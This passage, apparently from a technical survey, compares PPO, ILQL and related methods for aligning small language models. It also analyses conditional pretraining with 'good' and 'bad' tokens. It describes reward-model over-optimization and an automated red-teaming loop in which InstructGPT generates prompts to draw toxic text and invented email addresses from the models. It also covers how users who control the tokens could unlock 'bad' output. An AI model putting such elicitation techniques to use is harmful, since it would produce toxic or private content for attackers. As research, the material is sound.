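When Havrilla and colleagues trained PPO for too long or with too weak a KL penalty, the model overfitted heavily to the reward model, so they stopped runs early. PPO needed large batches to train reliably, and these also reduced overfitting because they meant fewer updates. The paper's main text gives a KL coefficient of 0.005 and a dialogue batch size of 128, but its appendix lists 0.01 and 256.

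PPO also depended on supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers skipped that stage on the dialogue task, PPO raised the reward only in the 6.9-billion and 20-billion-parameter models. Like Quark, PPO can reinforce a good answer only if the model writes one, and a small pretrained model rarely writes a helpful reply. ILQL avoids this problem because the dataset already contains good answers. For models the size of GPT-2, this may matter more than the saving in compute.

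The claim that ILQL is more robust to over-optimization has less support. Havrilla and colleagues describe it as a qualitative observation and give no measurements. Testing it properly would require training models with ILQL and PPO for increasing lengths of time and having people judge the results at each stage, to see when quality starts to fall.

Offline training does not guarantee this kind of robustness. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit comparisons with DPO and two related offline methods. As the models moved further from the original, their win rates first rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data, and the smallest model over-optimized almost immediately.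 The researchers did not test ILQL. Its expectile and conservatism term might protect it, but nobody in these studies measured whether they do.

There is better evidence that small models make PPO less stable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used most of trlX's PPO settings on the Anthropic dialogues, with three random seeds for each model size. At 125 million and 1 billion parameters, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training, while two other online methods remained stable. PPO was steadier at 6 billion parameters.

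Zhu and colleagues blame the adaptive KL penalty, which grew so large as the model drifted that it outweighed the reward. Havrilla and colleagues used a fixed coefficient for dialogue, so their runs may have avoided this problem. Zhu and colleagues also used update batches of only 8 and 2 for the two smaller models, far below trlX's recommended minimum of 128. Small batches can't be the whole explanation, though, because the steadier 6-billion-parameter model used a batch size of 1.

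In the same study, Zhu and colleagues found that ILQL and other offline methods added little to supervised fine-tuned models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters, and that ILQL did worse than advantage-weighted regression. However, they ran only one seed and labelled the data with reward-model scores, which Havrilla and colleagues had found to work less well than labels of +1 and −1. The test shows that ILQL's success depends on how it is trained, but it doesn't refute the trlX result.

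### What training did to other abilities

Training a model to be helpful can damage abilities it already had. Havrilla and colleagues tested the dialogue models on six standard benchmarks, including science questions, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives the average accuracy over all six.

| Training | 160M | 1.4B | 6.9B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 40.7% | 48.5% |
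| SFT | 22.5% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| SFT, then PPO | 22.5% | 28.9% | 33.7% | 38.3% |
| PPO without SFT | – | – | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| ILQL | 22.5% | 30.9% | 39.7% | 48.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the damage. PPO did not repair it or make it much worse. Without fine-tuning, PPO did little damage to the 20-billion-parameter model and slightly improved the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The damage grew with model size, from half a point at 160 million parameters to almost 11 points at 20 billion, so researchers could easily miss it in experiments on GPT-2-sized models.

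The largest drop was on the TriviaQA benchmark, where the 20-billion-parameter model's score fell from 25.9% to 4.1% after supervised fine-tuning, while ILQL's was 25.1%. One pass over helpful conversations seems unlikely to have erased most of the model's knowledge. The fine-tuned model may instead have answered in a chatty style that the benchmark marked as wrong.

ILQL kept far more of the original scores than the usual PPO pipeline, but the algorithms may have little to do with the difference. If the ILQL dialogue models started from the pretrained model, as the summarization models did, they skipped the fine-tuning stage that lowered the scores. The paper also doesn't specify whether the benchmarks used ILQL's value-adjusted probabilities or only those of the underlying language model. If they used only the language model's probabilities, the scores don't describe the system that the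 annotators rated. PPO without fine-tuning would be a fairer comparison, but the published win rates don't include it, so it is unclear whether that model became as helpful while keeping its abilities.

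## ILQL and PPO in text games and simulated dialogue

The trlX experiments rewarded single answers, so ILQL had little opportunity to plan over several turns. Abdulhai and colleagues compared ILQL with PPO on tasks where the reward depends on a whole game or conversation. Their benchmark, LMRL Gym, has five text games (a maze, a house to navigate, Wordle, chess and chess endgames) and three dialogues, in which the model guesses an object, guesses a city or sells a car. Each task has a fixed dataset for offline training and a simulator that responds to the model's moves or messages. Every model is tested in the simulator, and PPO also uses it to collect new data.

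The maze and the house each come in two versions, one that gives the model its location and one that doesn't, which brings the total to ten settings. The models were GPT-2 small for the games, GPT-2 medium for the guessing dialogues and GPT-2 XL for the car sales task. ILQL and PPO both started from a model trained to imitate the dataset.

### The scores

The raw rewards have very different ranges, so Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them. A return R above the dataset average becomes

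50 + 50 · (R − average) / (maximum − average),

and a return below it becomes

50 · (R − minimum) / (average − minimum).

A score of 50 matches the average game in the dataset, and 100 is the maximum. In Wordle, where each wrong guess loses one point, the dataset average is −4.12 and the maximum is −1.94, which a good scripted player achieved. ILQL averaged −2.04, which converts to a score of 97.7.

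The table also includes filtered fine-tuning, which imitates only the best games, and a simpler value method called Monte Carlo returns. This method trains the Q-function to predict the total reward that followed each token in the data, then adjusts the language model's choices much as ILQL does.

| Setting | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location given | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
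| Maze, location hidden | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House, location given | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House, location hidden | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

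ILQL scores higher than PPO in six settings and lower in four, but some of the differences are tiny and the table has no error bars. ILQL wins by a large margin in Wordle, Guess My City and both mazes, while PPO does so only in chess endgames.

The chess result provides almost no evidence about strategy, because no model won a full game. The scores mostly reflect illegal moves, which made up 22% of PPO's moves and 25% of ILQL's. Each illegal move lowers the return by one, but the lowest possible return is −401, so a difference of eight illegal moves per game changes the score by only one point.

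Two rows also appear to contain scaling errors. PPO's raw return in the maze with hidden location was −91.7, which the formula converts to 25.8, not the 42.4 listed. For Guess My City, the raw returns convert to about 68 for PPO and 81 for ILQL. With these corrections, ILQL still does better on both tasks, but its lead is larger in the maze and smaller in Guess My City.

### Where ILQL did better

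The maze was designed to reward joining good moves from different games. Its dataset has about 1,240 games in which 85% of the moves are random. Each game stays within one of three parts of the maze, and only games that started near the goal reached it. When the text gives the location, different games pass through identical states, so ILQL can carry the value of reaching the goal back from one game to another. Monte Carlo learning can't do this because it uses only the reward that followed within the same game. Each move loses one point, and ILQL lost an average of 6.97 points per game, while a perfect player would lose 6.84.

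ILQL's settings mattered here too. Abdulhai and colleagues used τ = 0.99 for the maze and 0.7 for every other task. Good moves are rare in the maze's mostly random data, so a lower τ would have kept the value estimates close to those of a random player.

PPO lost 37.7 points per game in the same maze. A player that solved two-thirds of the starting positions perfectly and failed completely on the rest would lose about the same number.

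Abdulhai and colleagues limited PPO to fewer than 100,000 samples, so its scores may understate what it could achieve with more. But this limit is a weak explanation for the maze result, because if a sample is one game, PPO could play up to 80 times as many games as the offline dataset contained.

In Wordle, PPO also scored lower than a simpler online method, filtered fine-tuning, which repeatedly generates games and imitates the best ones (84.2 against 95.2). Newly generated games were useful for this task, but PPO did not use them well.

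### Where PPO did better

Chess endgames offer fewer chances to combine recorded games, since about 93% of the positions in the dataset are unique. PPO can instead play on from the positions its own moves produce and learn from the results. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods like ILQL can't do much better than their fixed data allow.

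On 645 endgame positions that were not in the training data, PPO won 88.4% of games, Monte Carlo learning 69.3% and ILQL 56.7%. PPO's success depended on playing new games during training, since a version trained only on the fixed dataset won 28.4%, barely more than the imitation model's 26.2%.

The new games alone were not enough. When Abdulhai and colleagues trained imitation models on the games PPO had collected, the best one won 41.3% of its games. That is surprisingly low, because a good copy of PPO's final play should win almost as often as PPO. This model trained on the last ten rounds of PPO's games, or about 5,000 games if each round had the 512 listed in the settings. That may have been too few to learn from.

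### Why the simpler value method won the dialogues

Monte Carlo returns beat ILQL on all three dialogue tasks and on endgames. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that ILQL's Bellman updates are harder to scale to complex language. ILQL trains on estimates of future reward, which can be wrong, while the Monte Carlo method trains on the total reward recorded in the data. ILQL has the advantage that it can combine parts of different games, but free-form conversations offer few chances to do this.

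Tuning may explain part of the difference. In the dialogues, the Monte Carlo system multiplied its values by 16 when choosing tokens, while ILQL multiplied its values by 4. The raw gap in Twenty Questions was also small, about a third of a question per game, with average returns of −13.9 and −14.2.

### What happened when PPO became unstable

In some PPO runs, performance improved briefly and then collapsed. This happened mainly in the maze, and Abdulhai and colleagues could not identify the cause. A faulty reward model can't be the cause, because the maze reward counts moves. The critic may have contributed. It had to predict returns as low as −100, and because it shared a network with the policy, large prediction errors could have disturbed the policy too.

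The researchers tried tuning the KL coefficient and adding a supervised loss that keeps the model close to the recorded games. In their final settings, the KL coefficient for the maze is 0.1, ten times its value for most other tasks. The supervised loss has a weight of 10 for Wordle and zero everywhere else, so the final maze runs didn't use it. The paper doesn't compare results before and after either change, so it is unclear whether they helped. It concludes that the problem needs investigation "beyond hyperparameter tuning", which suggests that the researchers did not solve it.

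Abdulhai and colleagues describe no similar collapse for ILQL, but it also needed different settings for different tasks. The weight given to its value estimates when choosing tokens ranged from 1 to 32, and the weight of its conservatism term from 0.0001 to 1. Newer algorithms can still collapse on long tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports abrupt drops in reward when GRPO trains language-model agents.

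### What the games can show about toxicity and preferences

ILQL's advantage in the maze and Wordle probably doesn't carry over to toxicity tests, which score a single continuation and so leave little to plan or combine. In the simulated dialogues, which are closer to ordinary language use, ILQL did worse than a simpler method.

The benchmark also can't show which algorithm is more prone to over-optimizing a learned reward model, because the games use exact rules. Its rewards don't measure whether the model behaves well, either. In one published conversation, a seller trained with Monte Carlo returns refuses every discount and sells a $75,000 car to a buyer with a budget of $70,000. This counts as a success under the reward, although a person judging helpfulness might not consider it one.

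The instability result is more relevant to alignment. If PPO can collapse with a perfectly accurate reward, improving the reward model will not prevent every failure.

### Later value-based methods

Several later projects kept ILQL's general approach but changed what the value function evaluates. *ArCHer* (2024) trains a critic to rate complete utterances instead of individual tokens. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the worst-case error of a token-level critic is γ√L times that of an utterance-level critic, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, that factor is 7.6.

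In Twenty Questions with GPT-2, ArCHer reached an average return of −17 in fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. The PPO code came from LMRL Gym, where PPO had reached −14.9 on a smaller budget. The ArCHer experiment used a different simulated partner and apparently a smaller model, and the discrepancy shows that PPO's results depend heavily on the set-up. An offline version of ArCHer with the same expectile loss as ILQL scored −14.1, compared with −14.5 when an ordinary average replaced the expectile, so aiming above the average helped slightly on this task.

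In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) blamed ILQL's difficulties partly on its output layer for values, which starts from random weights and so doesn't use the token probabilities learned in pretraining. Their method stores the values in those probabilities. If a token follows a text half the time and has a value of 0.8, the model learns to give it a probability of about 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by the original 0.5 recovers the value.

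Q-SFT and ILQL scored about the same on Wordle (−2.11 and −2.08), but Q-SFT did better in Twenty Questions, scoring −13.1 to ILQL's −14.2. Q-SFT also beat ILQL on all six types of household task in a simulated home, where ILQL did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning on four of the six. Pretraining can't explain every difference, because Q-SFT also did better at chess, where both methods started from random weights.

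The Monte Carlo method has not consistently kept its lead in dialogue. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ILQL on two of the LMRL Gym dialogues and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The tests used kinds of objects, cars and products that were missing from the training data. The table shows average rewards, with Monte Carlo first and ILQL second.

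| Task and model | Less data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | 1.01 / 0.38 | 2.22 / 2.60 |
| Car Dealer, GPT-2 | 26.73 / 27.22 | 32.27 / 35.33 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | 0.24 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.31 |

With more data, ILQL was ahead in both dialogues, though its lead in Twenty Questions could be due to chance. Monte Carlo learning was ahead in the shop. Which method does better seems to depend on the task and the amount of data. Verma and colleagues did not test PPO.

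Other projects use the values to guide a much larger model. In *Planning without Search* (2025), Hong, Dragan and Levine trained a small network with the loss from implicit Q-learning, ILQL's parent method, to predict how likely various outcomes were. GPT-4 used these predictions to revise its plan before acting. This raised its WebShop score from 55.1 to 78.2, but a version that gave GPT-4 only a single number for its chance of success scored 55.4. *DiPS* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning to choose a persuasion strategy for each turn of a conversation about evacuating from danger. In both systems, the value function evaluates plans or strategies, and a language model writes the text.

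*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with a method that trains a critic to predict future events in words. The critic retains the Bellman idea of building each prediction from the next one, but unlike ILQL, it learns online. The table gives PPO's result first and the new method's second.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, games won | 17.2% / 26.0% | 24.0% / 32.1% |
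| Retail customer service, success rate | 31% / 42% | 52% / 56% |
| Difficult mathematics, accuracy | 52.3% / 56.2% | 73.4% / 72.7% |

The new method beat PPO on both conversational tasks at both model sizes. In mathematics, where the model gives a single answer, it did better than PPO with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one. Toxicity and preference tasks that score one reply share the single-answer format of the mathematics test.

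## Five ways to use feedback labels while pretraining a 124-million-parameter model

Quark, ILQL and PPO all adjust a model that has already learned to imitate web text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied feedback from the start of pretraining. They trained small models from scratch with five objectives that use scores for the training text, and compared them with standard pretraining, which imitates all the text equally. Conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" token in front of each sentence, did best overall. The pretraining experiments had no PPO baseline because a model with random weights doesn't produce text good enough to reward.

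### Three targets and their automatic scorers

All the models used the GPT-2 small architecture and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about 27 per parameter. Earlier scaling research had found this to be roughly the most efficient amount for a model of that size. Each of the three targets had its own scorer.

| Target | Training text | Scorer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | Minus the probability of toxicity |
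| No personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, a detector of personal data | Minus the number of items found per character |
| Python that follows the PEP8 style guide | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a style checker | Minus the number of violations per character |

Software produced every score, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. Detoxify comes closest to human feedback because it was trained on a large set of labelled comments. PEP8 covers style, such as spacing and line length, so code that follows it can still be wrong. Scrubadub looks for email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, but also for the names of people, places and organizations, so a model with a perfect score would never name anyone. For example, Scrubadub would count "Marie Curie worked in Paris" as two leaks.

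After training, each model wrote 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt. The scorer used in training also scored these texts, as in the Quark experiments. The misalignment score is the negative of the reward, averaged over the texts, so lower is better.

### Conditional training on a three-sentence document

Conditional training has four steps:

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and score each one.
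2. Put the "good" token in front of every segment whose reward reaches a threshold, and the "bad" token in front of the others.
3. Train on the tagged text with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. To generate text, start with the "good" token.

For example, a document might read "The council met on Tuesday. The mayor was late again. What an idiot." The threshold for toxicity was 0.00056, so if Detoxify gave the three sentences toxicity probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0010 and 0.97, the first would get the "good" token and the other two would get "bad". The model would learn to write all three sentences, each after its token.

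The harmless remark about the mayor gets the same "bad" token as the insult because the threshold is strict. One of the paper's authors explained, in a comment on a blog post also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, that only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good. For personal information and PEP8 the threshold was zero, so a single detected item or violation was enough for a "bad" token.

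Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, the usual practice in earlier work with control tokens. Tagging the whole document would have given the council meeting and the insult the same label.

The loss covers the control tokens too, so the model learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. To stop it from switching to "bad" partway through a text, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of that token to zero during generation. For prose they also blocked further "good" tokens, so only the opening sentence had a label. The only unlabelled sentences in the training data were the 1% that the researchers left untagged, which slightly improved the model's capabilities and barely reduced its alignment. For code they let the model generate a "good" token before each line and removed these tokens afterwards.

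The post argues that conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit a faulty scorer, because the model learns to imitate text above a threshold and isn't trained to push the score any higher. This resembles quantilization, a proposal to have an AI system choose at random from the top few percent of its options instead of always taking the best one. If 5% of sentences count as good, and Detoxify wrongly scores some kind of insult as good, a model that follows its labels perfectly can produce that insult at most 20 times as often after the "good" token as it appears in the training text, whereas a model that only maximizes reward has no such limit.

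### The same document under the other objectives

Filtering averages the sentence scores in each document and discards any document whose average is above a cut-off, which was 0.00078 for toxicity. The council document averages 0.32, so the filter discards all of it, including the two harmless sentences. Without the insult, it would average 0.0007 and the filter would keep it. The filter kept the 25% of documents with the lowest averages, and the model trained on them about four times to reach 3.32 billion tokens.

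Unlikelihood training keeps every document but lowers the probability of each token in the low-scoring sentences. Its cut-off for toxicity was also 0.00078, far below the toxicity score of anything a reader would call toxic, so it would teach the model to avoid both the remark about the mayor and the insult. For personal information and PEP8, it penalized only segments with at least one detected fault.

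Reward-weighted regression trains on everything and gives better sentences more weight. The table shows how four of the objectives treat each sentence.

| Sentence | Toxicity | Conditional training | Filtering | Unlikelihood | Reward-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday. | 0.0004 | Learned after "good" | Discarded | Learned | Weight 1.00 |
| The mayor was late again. | 0.0010 | Learned after "bad" | Discarded | Discouraged | Weight 1.00 |
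| What an idiot. | 0.97 | Learned after "bad" | Discarded | Discouraged | Weight 0.38 |

Even the insult keeps more than a third of its weight, so the model still learns to write it. The setting chosen for personal information was much weaker. A 50-character sentence with one name has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998, which makes the method almost identical to standard pretraining.

Advantage-weighted regression compares the sentence's reward with the prediction of a value function, which is one extra output layer on the language model, so each word's weight in the loss depends on its position. Once a sentence contains an insult, the value function predicts a low reward, so the following words have an advantage close to zero and get nearly full weight.

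### Toxicity scores and divergence from GPT-3

Standard pretraining ended with a toxicity misalignment score of 0.0141 and conditional training with 0.0011, almost 13 times lower. Over 4,096 texts, those averages equal about 58 completely toxic texts and fewer than 5. Korbak and colleagues found about as large a reduction in the worst text from each set of 25. On personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013, or one detected item in about 770 characters. The scores of the conditional and filtered models were still falling when training ended, so more data would probably have lowered them further.

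To measure capability, the researchers used the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 wrote 4,096 texts, x₁ to x_N, and the estimate for each small model π is

(1/N) · Σ log(p(xₙ)/π(xₙ)),

where p is the probability that GPT-3 gives to the text. For code, a 12-billion-parameter Codex model took GPT-3's place. Every small model faces the same texts, so p contributes the same amount to each score. The ranking depends only on how well each model predicts what GPT-3 writes.

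This measure favors standard pretraining because GPT-3 was itself trained to imitate the web, including its insults. Suppose that 2% of GPT-3's texts are offensive, and that one small model gives them a hundredth of the probability that another does. The first model's divergence is higher by 0.02 · log 100 ≈ 0.09, even if the models are otherwise the same. The measure also puts conditional training at a disadvantage because its "good" token stands for the safest 5% of sentences, and most of GPT-3's sentences would not qualify. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards standard pretraining. They got very similar results when they replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions.

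A method is on the alignment-capability frontier if no other method has both a lower misalignment score and a lower divergence. Conditional training was the only one of the five on the frontier for all three targets. Filtering had the lowest or second-lowest misalignment score on every target, but the largest divergence on personal information and PEP8. Unlikelihood training made the model much less toxic but achieved little on personal information or PEP8. The two weighted-regression methods barely improved on standard pretraining and had a significantly higher divergence.

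Filtering had the lowest misalignment score on PEP8. The post and a caption in the paper describe conditional training as optimal on that target, but the paper's body text contradicts them.

### What the benchmarks add

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pretraining for both text targets, toxicity and personal information. Most of the other methods lost accuracy, especially when the target was toxicity. Unlikelihood training matched standard pretraining for personal information but did very badly for toxicity, possibly because its strict toxicity cut-off discourages a lot of ordinary prose.

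The researchers also fine-tuned the models for the two text targets on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark that tests a model's understanding of language without requiring it to write anything. The tasks include judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average scores.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity | Personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
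| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

OpenAI's original GPT-2 small scored 76.0, and a network with random weights scored 53.4. Most of the averages vary by less than one point between fine-tuning runs, so the top five methods for personal information are hard to separate. The paper reports no repeated pretraining runs, so this variation doesn't include differences between pretraining runs.

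The weighted-regression methods might have done better on toxicity with smaller batches. Both used batches of 1,024 for that target, while every other method used 64. Since the amount of text was fixed, they made only one-sixteenth as many updates, and the reward-weighted model scored not far above a model with random weights on GLUE. With batches of 64 on personal information, the same two methods scored close to standard pretraining. The researchers chose each method's batch size by its training loss, but the toxicity results may reflect the number of updates as much as the weighting.

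The methods ranked differently on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short programs that are then checked with tests. All the feedback methods did worse than standard pretraining, except that filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or either kind of weighted regression, and unlikelihood training did worst.

This result weakens the case for conditional training on code. Filtering had the largest divergence from Codex but was the best feedback method on HumanEval, so divergence predicted programming ability poorly on this target. If HumanEval replaced divergence as the capability measure, filtering would equal or beat conditional training on capability and beat it on style, and conditional training would no longer be on the frontier for all three targets. Filtering may do well on HumanEval because people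 who format their files carefully also write better programs, so a filter for style selects useful training data.

Conditional training also made the models' output less diverse, as did filtering to a lesser degree. Korbak and colleagues measured this by how evenly each model spread its words over 2,048 samples. Within a single text, models trained with these two methods repeated words hardly more than models with standard pretraining did. The other three methods kept normal variety across texts but led to slightly more repetition within them. None of the five methods made a model collapse into repeating itself. Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a model imitates only the safest part of its training text.

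The paper cites earlier findings that filtering out toxic text can amplify social biases. Conditional training with such a strict threshold could do the same. If a classifier gives slightly higher toxicity scores to any sentence that mentions a certain group, most of those sentences will be labeled "bad" and the model will rarely write about that group.

### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

Unprompted samples show how a model behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it. To test the models under pressure, the researchers used InstructGPT as an adversary. It started with a pool of prompts, which for toxicity came from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts and for the other targets were handwritten. Each round then had three steps:

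1. Have the model under test write 512 responses to each new prompt, and give the prompt the average misalignment score of those responses.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool, favoring those with high scores.
3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask it for more prompts of the same kind, and add 20 new ones to the pool.

In step 2, the chance of drawing a prompt is proportional to exp(u/β), where u is its score. For toxicity, β was 0.1, so a prompt with a score of 0.3 was about seven times as likely to serve as an example as one with a score of 0.1. The search therefore moves towards prompts that score highly against the model being tested. The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model and target.

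Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust, judging by the average score of the prompts in the pool. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average after ten rounds was still far below the standard model's after one. Every feedback method beat standard pretraining on every target, except unlikelihood training on personal information.

Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity. The most effective prompts against the standard model were crude insults, which drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96. Responses to the best prompts against the conditional model averaged about 0.16, and those to the best prompt against the unlikelihood model averaged 0.008. But the unlikelihood model also did badly on LAMBADA, and a model that has learned to avoid much of ordinary English will avoid insults as well.

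Conditional training compares less favorably with standard training on the worst prompts than on average. For personal information, the conditional model produced 0.058 detected items per character when prompted with a list of invented email addresses, while the standard model produced 0.036 on its worst prompt. On PEP8, the worst scores were 0.71 for the conditional model and 0.41 for the standard model, though these include violations in the prompt itself. The control token may be part of the problem. In this test "good" came before the adversarial prompt, but in training it never came before a list of email addresses, so the token and the prompt called for different text and the model could follow the prompt.

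All the methods kept getting worse over successive rounds of attack, and none had levelled off after ten. Feedback during pretraining made attacks harder, but a more persistent adversary would have found more effective prompts.

### What a model may gain from labelled bad text

A document that contains an insult also contains grammar, facts and arguments. Filtering discards all of it, while conditional training still trains the model to predict the whole document. The post describes conditional training as separating what a model learns from what it writes. The LAMBADA results support this idea, since the conditionally trained model kept its accuracy and the filtered model did not. The GLUE results give it little support because the two methods differ by only about a point or less. The filtered model was also trained on each document four times, so repetition may explain some of its lower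 performance.

A second possible benefit is that the model learns what toxic text looks like, which it may need to know to avoid producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the mixture. The table gives toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100, for models trained with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. Steering here means shifting the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

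| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic but responded better to every treatment. Simple classifiers using its internal activations also distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that.

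The 4chan posts had no labels, so the experiment is evidence for exposing a model to bad text, but not for using control tokens. Li and colleagues also tried two earlier methods that insert a toxicity label before each sentence. These lowered the score on RealToxicityPrompts only slightly, to 28.3 and 30.1, but cut toxicity by about half on another test. If the labelled text was the clean corpus, it contained few toxic sentences to label.

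Removing all the unsafe text can even make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained one model on unfiltered web text and another on only the safest part of it. After safety training and some further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the first complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the second with 43.8%.

These findings apply to some kinds of unwanted content more than others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data, and their models resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. They suggest that exposure to bad text helps with tendencies that don't depend on precise facts, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. Specialized knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so filtering can keep it out.

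Rathi and Radford (2026) offer an explanation for the difference in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They hid medical words and phrases from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the largest to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing many ordinary questions. Removing whole medical documents worked less well, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. To refuse medical questions, a model that has not seen medical words only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic sentences consist mostly of words that also occur in harmless text, so a model has to learn which combinations are offensive.

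Of the three targets in the conditional-training experiments, toxicity is most clearly a tendency rather than knowledge. Personal information is partly knowledge, because a real person's phone number is a precise fact, but a model gains little from learning that number, with or without a label.

### The objection that the model can still write it

Conditional training teaches a model to generate bad text as well as it can after a "bad" token. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that this makes control-token methods vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate the tokens. The risk is greatest when a developer releases the model's weights, because users can then put any token before a prompt.

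In the comments on the post, one of the authors confirmed that the models tend to write toxic text after "bad". But that text should be only a little more toxic than an ordinary pretrained model's. About 95% of the sentences in the corpus carried the "bad" token, so a model sampling after it imitates nearly the whole corpus. Even if the "good" sentences contained no toxicity at all, the average toxicity of the "bad" sentences would be only about 5% higher than that of the whole corpus.

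Readers of the post proposed several ways to disable this mode. One was to delete the "bad" token before release, much as Lu and colleagues suggested for Quark's low-reward tokens. This might not help much, because the researchers had already blocked "bad" in the adversarial test and the prompts still got the model to produce insults and email addresses. Another proposal was to replace half of the "bad" text with random noise, though the author agreed that this would probably also harm the model's writing after "good".

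The objection is strongest for personal information. A conditional model trains on every phone number and address in its corpus and may memorize some of them. Filtering would keep most of that information out of the model, leaving little for an attacker to recover.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to learn from bad text without learning to write it. The toxic words stay in the text, but the model is trained to predict only the harmless words. Some of these follow an insult, so the model has to make sense of the insult to predict them. A second version uses the unlikelihood loss to discourage the most toxic words. They tested both versions by continuing to train OLMo-1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit discussions with toxic content. Both recognized toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same text, and wrote much less toxic text. Training on only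 the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. They did not compare either version with control tokens, so it is unclear how much of conditional training's benefit a model could get this way.

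## Feedback during pretraining compared with feedback afterwards

Conditional training from the start made a small model much less toxic than standard pretraining did, but the standard model received no feedback. Developers usually pretrain on ordinary text and add feedback later. Korbak and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments in which feedback began partway through training.

### Starting at the halfway point and at 90%

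The researchers took two saved copies of each standard model, one from halfway through its 3.32 billion training tokens and one from the 90% mark, and trained each copy on the remaining text with each of the five feedback objectives. Models given feedback early or late therefore saw about the same amount of text, with the documents in the same order. The table gives the results for personal information, scored as the number of detected items per character.

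| Feedback began | Tokens with feedback | Score | Characters per detected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 |
| Halfway | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 |
| At 90% | About 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 |

Korbak and colleagues write that the score of 0.0023 came from fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens". This must be a slip for 330 million, because 3.3 billion would have doubled the total training budget. Their chart legends give 330 million, and they explain in the same paragraph that the gap widens when fewer tokens remain for fine-tuning.

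The paper also describes early feedback on personal information as "two to three times more effective" than feedback on the last tenth, but the scores differ by a factor of only 1.8. The claim could still be right if it refers to the improvement over standard pretraining, which would require the standard model's score to be between about 0.0028 and 0.0033.

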